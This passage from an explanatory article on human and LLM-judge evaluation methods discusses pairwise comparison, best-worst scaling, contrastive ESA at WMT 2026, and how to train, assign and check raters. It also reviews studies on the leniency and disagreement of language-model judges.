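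Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between two translations without marking errors costs about a third less than MQM. They warn that this coarser method may miss subtle differences, yet it separated more pairs of systems than either form of MQM. There was no outside standard to check whether those extra differences were real. For one pair of English-to-German systems, both forms of MQM significantly favoured one system, while the choices slightly favoured the other. The translators did the single MQM ratings in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so some of the gain in consistency may be due to experience.

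Raters comparing two outputs may favour the longer or more polished one, or the one on the left. Their overall choice also doesn't show which quality decided it. An evaluator can instead ask about criteria such as faithfulness, fluency and style separately, though *FiRE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes a lack of direct human comparisons of this kind. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, from one pair for two systems to 66 for 12.

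### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling reduces the number of comparisons raters make. Raters see a small set of outputs, usually four, and pick only the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. If the rater compared the same five pairs one at a time, they would read two outputs for each pair, or ten in total, instead of four.

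A simple score for each output or system is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

which runs from −1 to 1. An output that raters saw ten times and chose as best six times and worst once scores 0.5. Scores are fair only if every system meets similar competition, so the evaluator should choose the sets at random or balance them.

The five settled pairs are not independent evidence, because a rater who misreads A can get up to three of them wrong at once. Raters also have to name a best and a worst output even if all four are equally good, so some choices will be random. Long outputs make the task much harder, because the rater has to remember all four.

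From 2008 to 2016, WMT used an even more demanding format, in which raters ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst. A complete ranking compares all ten pairs of translations, but it is practical mainly for short texts. Zouhar and colleagues asked translators how many translations of a document they could handle at once, and the answers ranged from two to four.

### Contrastive rating and WMT 2026

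In the contrastive version of ESA, a rater sees several translations of a document together, marks the errors in each and gives each a score from 0 to 100, using the described bands. To find how many translations are best to show at once, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate nine systems' and one human translator's English-to-Japanese translations of texts from WMT 2025. The last two columns come from averaging and comparing the ten published scores.

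| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment | Average score | Gap between best and worst translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 | 16.5 |

The paper recommends three translations, which cut the time per segment by 31% and gave the closest agreement. The time saving is convincing because raters read the source text only once for all three.

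The gain in rating quality is less certain. With three translations on screen, the gap between raters' scores for the same translation shrank by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst of the ten translators shrank by 17%. Raters differ less whenever all the scores are closer together, so their closer agreement does not show that they had become better at telling translations apart. A separate measure, how well part of the data reproduced the full ranking, improved only from 0.802 to 0.813.

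Raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on screen than with one, which goes against the idea that seeing several outputs helps raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. However, Song and colleagues found that translators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw them side by side, including many that the same translators had not marked before. The difference might depend on whether raters use the time they save to look more carefully.

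Other outputs on the screen can also affect a score. Raters scored a translation about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. This effect is smaller than most differences between systems, and choosing at random which outputs appear together spreads the effect evenly.

WMT adopted the contrastive approach for 2026. It planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). In 2025, it had used automatic measures to choose which systems people rated, but the system that those measures ranked first in nearly every language did considerably worse with human raters. WMT's (2026) call for a related task on automatic evaluation specifies contrastive ESA. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the subtitle of the published findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

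"Dynamic" means that the leading systems receive more ratings. The procedure "gradually samples weaker systems less and less", according to another WMT call (2026). Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), who include several of the organisers, describe one way to do this in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. They first rate every system on a few texts, then choose which system to rate next with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With ten systems, the leader receives about 34% of the later ratings, the second 17% and the last 3%. In their simulations of translation evaluations, uneven allocation ranked the top systems better than equal allocation did.

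Uneven allocation can make averages misleading if the hardest texts come first. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard text and 90 on an easy one, while system B scores 65 on the hard text and has no score on the easy one. A's average is 75 and B's is 65, although B did better on the only text they share. The paper's solution is to estimate each text's difficulty and use it to predict the missing scores. A scored 30 points higher on the easy text, so B's predicted score there is 95, which raises its average to 80. The correction assumes that difficulty changes every system's score by the same number of points, which fails near a ceiling. If A had scored 98 on the easy text, B's predicted score would be 103 out of 100.

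### Testing whether tied fives hide a difference

An evaluator who already has many top scores can check whether the top-scoring outputs differ in quality by comparing two outputs for the same prompt, usually from different systems, that every rater gave a 5.

1. Collect as many such pairs as possible and hide which system wrote each output.
2. Show every pair to at least two raters, in an order chosen at random for each rater.
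3. Ask each rater to choose the better output, even if the difference seems small.
4. Count how often two raters chose the same output.

If the raters could see no difference, they would agree on about half of the pairs. With 40 pairs, they would agree on 28 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard to judge, 70% agreement would mean that each rater picked the generally preferred output about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). The random order matters because two raters who both favour the left side would otherwise seem to agree about quality.

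Counting how often raters agree on individual pairs is a better test of whether they can tell outputs apart than counting each system's wins. If system X writes the better answer to half the prompts and system Y to the other half, the two will have equal numbers of wins even though raters see a clear difference in every pair. Counting wins is a useful second step because it shows whether the differences favour one system.

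Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing whole systems. In two of the Chinese-to-English system pairs, MQM ratings of single translations showed no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.21), but translators who simply chose between the outputs clearly preferred one system in each pair (p < 0.001 for both). In one English-to-German pair, none of the three formats showed a difference, so finding harder texts would probably have been more useful than changing the format again.

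Two raters may consistently prefer the same output because it is longer, even if it is no more correct. Asking them for a short reason, or checking whether the preferred outputs are usually longer, helps to rule this out. Raters may also express no preference because they do not know enough to see a real difference. To test for this, the evaluator can include pairs in which an expert has identified a small but important difference. If raters miss it, the panel needs more expertise before anyone concludes that the outputs are equally good.

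### What comparison cannot show

Comparisons can show which output is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If two answers both give a dangerous dose, one of them will still win. A standard model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the limitation explicit. It gives each system a strength β, and the probability that raters prefer system *i* to system *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

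A system that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. As in the Rasch model, adding the same amount to every strength leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether a group of systems is excellent or poor, however many people take part.

An anchor output, such as an answer to each prompt that experts agree is just acceptable, can supply the missing reference point. If raters prefer a system's output to that answer on 95% of prompts, the system usually exceeds the minimum, provided that the raters notice serious errors. However, writing such an answer for every prompt takes a lot of work, and the experts who set the minimum may themselves be lenient.

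Contrastive ESA does produce scores on a fixed scale, but they are no more certain than other ratings. In the English-to-Japanese experiment, the average rose by four points when raters saw three translations instead of one, although the translations were the same. An evaluator who needs both a ranking and a check against a standard should therefore plan for two kinds of evidence:

| Purpose | Suitable format | Prompts | Main risk |
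|---|---|---|---|
| Judging typical quality against a standard | Scale with described levels, checked with anchor outputs | Representative | Raters interpret the levels leniently |
| Checking that answers contain essential information | Checklist | Representative | An unlisted error goes unnoticed |
| Learning which errors a system makes | MQM | Representative for error rates, hard for finding weaknesses | Raters miss errors or mark them inconsistently |
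| Scoring quality and locating errors at lower cost | ESA | Representative or hard | Overall scores crowd near the top |
| Choosing between two strong systems | Side-by-side comparison | Hard | Style or length decides the choice |
| Ranking many short outputs | Best-worst scaling | Hard | Raters must choose even when outputs are equal |
| Ranking several systems and scoring each one | Contrastive ESA | Hard, with a representative set reported separately | Scores shift with the number and quality of outputs shown |
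| Finding out whether top scores hide a difference | Tied-pairs test | Those already rated | Raters share a preference unrelated to quality |

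## Selecting, instructing and assigning raters

Raters can differ widely in leniency even when they score the same outputs in the same format. Some are lenient because of what they know about an output's origin or what they stand to gain from its score. Others are lenient because they lack expertise, time or clear instructions. Each cause needs its own remedy, and some of the best evidence on what works comes from job appraisal, where raters judge people instead of text.

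### Knowing the system and having a stake in it

Raters who know which system wrote an output may let their expectations of that system influence their scores. Blinding is meant to prevent this by hiding the source. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, had three specialists score six chatbots' answers about a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord. The researchers removed the chatbots' names, gave all the answers the same layout and showed them to each specialist in a different random order.

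Raters may still recognise a system from its style, as the oral cancer specialists did. An evaluator can check by asking them to guess the source of each output after they finish scoring, but correct guesses don't prove that the scores are biased. To measure any bias, the evaluator can show the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of raters and give only one group the systems' names.

People with a stake in the result can also influence it in ways that blinding does not prevent. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two medical models built by John Snow Labs, the company behind the study. Doctors who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred the company's smaller model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o, depending on the criterion. They could not easily favour the company on purpose, but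 its researchers had designed the tasks and chosen the criteria, one of which was conciseness. Using independent raters therefore only partly solves the problem unless someone independent also chooses the prompts and criteria.

Job appraisal research shows how much the purpose of a rating can matter. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 studies in which researchers varied the purpose of the ratings. Ratings meant for decisions such as pay or promotion averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings meant for research or staff development, or 0.32 after a correction for unreliable ratings. The effect depended heavily on the setting:

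| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Real workplaces, 0.41 | Laboratories, 0.09 |
| Raters | Members of organisations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Managers rating staff, 0.40 | Staff rating managers, 0.09 |
| Material | People observed live, 0.41 | Written descriptions, 0.15 |

Only four studies used written descriptions, and their result did not differ significantly from the result for live observation. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a manager who gives a low rating may have to face an unhappy employee and may cost that person a pay rise. An outside panel scoring a chatbot's text faces neither problem, so the effect is probably small there.

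Raters could be more lenient when they are a developer's own staff scoring a product before launch, or contractors who hope the client will rehire them. The evaluator can choose raters with no stake in the result and withhold their individual scores from the developer. Jawahar and Williams also suggest holding raters accountable for their ratings, though they found little research on how to do this in real workplaces. For text, an evaluator could ask for a short reason with each score and check a sample of the reasons.

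### Expertise and time

Large testing companies train and monitor their raters, many of whom score examinations as a career. AI developers often hire crowd workers or bring in experts for a single project. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that these groups of raters may be smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual raters can affect the results more.

Raters with a relevant degree may still miss errors, so a qualification test can check how well they find them before the work begins. Suppose that candidates read ten outputs with one planted error each and must find at least seven. A candidate who usually catches 80% of such errors has an 88% chance of passing, while one who catches 40% has a 5% chance. The test also needs some outputs without errors, or a candidate could pass by objecting to everything.

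Even qualified raters miss errors when they hurry, and paying per output encourages them to hurry. At one dollar per output, a rater earns $60 an hour by spending one minute on each output and $10 an hour by spending six. Hourly pay removes this incentive, and recorded times show who is still rushing. In the English-to-Russian re-rating, the slower panels marked more errors, but the panels also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to hourly pay or pay per output, then compare how many planted errors they catch.

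### Training to a common standard

If the instructions do not explain what separates a 4 from a 5, each rater has to decide, and some will be generous. Psychologists address this with frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard. Adapted to outputs, it has four steps:

1. The trainer explains each criterion and what each score means.
2. The raters discuss example outputs at different levels of quality.
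3. Each rater scores practice outputs alone.
4. The trainer reveals the reference scores and explains the reasons for them.

The most useful examples are answers near the boundary between two scores, such as a strong 4 beside a weak 5, and answers with misleading strengths, such as a well-written one with a dangerous error.

Warning raters about leniency is easier but seems to work less well. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training in accurate rating, training about common rating errors, both or neither. They then rated people on videotape. The accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. The error training reduced halo effects but changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Telling raters to "avoid giving too many fives" is therefore a weak substitute for showing them examples of what deserves a 5.

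Later research mostly supports training raters to a standard. In *Rater training revisited*, a meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) conclude that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. But in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of technical skill assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or to none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and the training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for such basic tasks, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

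These results probably apply to text when raters see an output's qualities but don't know what score to give. They apply less when raters miss errors, because an hour of training can teach raters to give a 2 to an output with a wrong drug dose, but it can't teach them the correct dose of every drug.

Training can also make raters more lenient. If the reference scores are a point too high, raters who learn to match them will all score a point too high, and their agreement will improve. The evaluator should therefore get the reference scores from experts outside the project, and hold back some anchor outputs from training to test the raters afterwards.

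### Drift during a session

Raters may become more lenient as they tire, or harsher as they learn what to look for. Giving each rater the outputs in a different random order stops this drift from favouring one system. Random ordering does not show whether drift occurred, but the evaluator can detect it by repeating some anchor outputs late in the session. Raters may remember these outputs, so it helps to leave a day between the two readings or to use new anchors with the same reference scores.

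A handful of repeats is too few to detect drift in one rater. If the change between a rater's early and late scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, detecting an average drift of half a point with 80% power takes about 20 repeats (7.85 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5)²). Four raters who each repeat five anchors also provide 20 comparisons, but these can detect only drift the raters share.

### Forced score distributions

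Some employers prevent uniformly high ratings by fixing how many people can receive each rating. An evaluator could do the same with outputs, for example by requiring a rater to give each score from 1 to 5 to exactly four of 20 outputs. This would spread out the scores, but the differences between them might not reflect real differences in quality.

Suppose the 20 outputs are equally good and ten come from each of two systems. A rater who has to spread the scores can only do so arbitrarily. If the rater does it at random, the gap between the two systems' averages will have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, although the true gap is zero. Adding raters reduces this noise if they choose independently. But if they all break ties in favour of longer answers, the false gap remains and their agreement makes it look convincing.

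A forced distribution can also hide a real difference between two systems, because both average exactly 3 if raters apply it separately to each system's outputs. Evaluators can't tell from the scores whether outputs meet a standard either, because some outputs must receive a 1 even if all are excellent. An evaluator who wants to order outputs by quality can ask for a ranking, allow ties and report the result as a ranking.

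### An assignment plan that links raters

When there are too many outputs for every rater to score them all, the evaluator has to divide them so that the raters remain comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, but warn that this is not enough if two groups of raters have no outputs in common.

With a smaller budget, raters can still score some of the same outputs. Suppose two systems each answer 20 prompts, giving 40 outputs, and four raters (P, Q, R and S) are available. Two raters score each output, in rotating pairs, and all four also score five anchor outputs.

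| Prompts | Outputs | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 5–8 | 8 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9–11 | 6 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 12–14 | 6 | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 15–17 | 6 | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| 18–20 | 6 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Anchors | 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Each of the four raters scores 20 ordinary outputs and the five anchors, for 100 ratings in total. The same pair of raters scores both systems' answers to a prompt, so their general leniency cancels when the evaluator compares the systems. Any two raters share at least 11 outputs and are also linked through the other two raters. The many-facet Rasch model can use all these links together.

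With a chance variance of 0.30, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of the difference in leniency between any two raters is about 0.18 points, compared with about 0.21 without the anchors. This is only a slight improvement. The anchors are useful mainly because their reference scores can reveal leniency that all four raters share. They should include middling and poor outputs, because an output that every rater scores 5 doesn't show how the raters differ in leniency.

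A simpler plan would have P and Q score system X's 20 outputs and R and S score system Y's, with no anchors. Each output would still have two raters. Suppose that X averages 4.6 and Y averages 4.2. These three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | X's quality | Leniency of P and Q | Y's quality | Leniency of R and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | 4.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| P and Q are more lenient | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
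| Some of each | 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

Having each pair score more of its own outputs would not separate rater leniency from output quality, and neither would excellent agreement within each pair. Having all four raters score one output would separate them in principle, but the standard error of the difference in leniency between the two pairs would be 0.55 points. With five such outputs, it would be 0.24. Another solution is to mix the two systems' outputs and divide them between the pairs at random, so that each pair scores outputs of similar average quality.

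### Whether language models avoid the problem

Many language models that score outputs, often called judges, give scores near the maximum, even though they don't get tired or have a reason to seek another contract. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 10.

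Ties were common as a result. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced this to 27.1%, and in most of the pairs that were no longer tied, the better answer scored higher. Girrbach and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. An answer with a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 10 scores 9.3, while one with a 95% chance of a 9 and a 5% chance of an 8 scores 8.95. This method matched or improved on the judges' ordinary scores in most tests, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. These judges are older models, and newer ones may use the scale differently.

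Model judges, like human raters, can score too leniently and still be useful for ranking. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to research-level mathematics problems. For each problem, five of the nine solutions written by language models were incorrect. Two Qwen judges gave scores concentrated near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. When the researchers averaged 64 scores per solution, the larger Qwen judge separated correct from incorrect solutions almost as well as the larger GPT-OSS judge.

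LLM judges can also be too harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, the models' averages ranged from 30 points too high to 189 points too low. The models' correlations with the human scores did not reveal this difference, since all were between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays, the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The extremes of a group of 11 will naturally be further apart than two people, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

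A shared scoring guide does not remove such differences. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gave two judges the same guide for scoring answers to 40 cases about treating blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers 431 points out of 480, and GPT-4o gave them 273. Gemini sometimes answered the wrong case, and Claude tended to give those answers partial credit for sound reasoning, while GPT-4o gave almost none. The study had no human scores to show which judge was more accurate. A worked example of how to score an answer to the wrong case might have removed much of the disagreement.

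A judge's leniency can also vary with what it is rating. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one set of test conversations and among the harshest on another. On the second set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model below the panel's average but its own outputs 0.41 points above it. But each of Dinc and Ardic's two judges ranked the other's answers above its own, so self-preference is not universal.

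Better instructions can make judges stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten LLM judges on 600 answers to very difficult questions. The judges were given the correct answers and marked 96.5% of the 600 accurately. Detailed instructions with examples lowered the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Both figures are based on few answers, since a judge with average accuracy makes only 21 errors in 600.

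The reference labels in that experiment also came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and instructions gave the same verdict on an answer, the researchers accepted it as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 labels, so the experiment could not detect most errors that nearly all the judges shared. Such errors may be common in harder tasks. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges that check whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

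Adding judges improves accuracy less than expected because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when errors are correlated. For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their votes lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 81.6%.

Model judges therefore need human-scored anchor outputs as much as human raters do. In Sunkavalli's experiment, correcting each judge's average with 100 anchor essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and ten anchors achieved most of that reduction. The correction could not fix disagreements about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%.

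The correction also stops being valid when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would reliably detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would require about 100 essays.

### What to report

Readers can judge a set of high ratings only if they know how the evaluator obtained them. An invented report on the four-rater plan could include these details:

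| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and background of raters | Four kidney specialists with 6 to 20 years' experience, none with ties to a developer. All passed a test with ten planted errors. |
| Blinding | The evaluator hid the systems' names and standardised the layout. Raters guessed the source correctly 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. |
| Training | One hour, with 12 practice outputs and reference scores from two outside experts. |
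| Assignment | Two raters per output in rotating pairs, five anchors scored by all, and a random order for each rater. |
| Time | Hourly pay. Each rater's median was between three and six minutes per output. |
| Scores from each rater | Rater P gave nine fives, seven fours, three threes, one two and no ones. The report gives the same counts for Q, R and S. |
| Outside checks | Raters found 12 of 20 planted errors and scored the anchors 0.4 points above the reference on average. |

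The counts for each rater let readers calculate the share of top scores and other statistics that the evaluator left out. The report should give the anchor and planted-error results even when they are poor, since these are the only items in the table that compare the scores with something outside the panel.

Li and colleagues provide several of these details. They list each specialist's post, field and years of experience, describe the training manual and publish the ratings in full. They also report the ICC both for a single rater (0.535 to 0.759, depending on the criterion) and for the average of three raters (0.775 to 0.904).

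For a model judge, the equivalent details are its exact version, the date, the full instructions and settings, and its results on outputs that people have scored. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language research in which fewer than 8% of the studies using a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.
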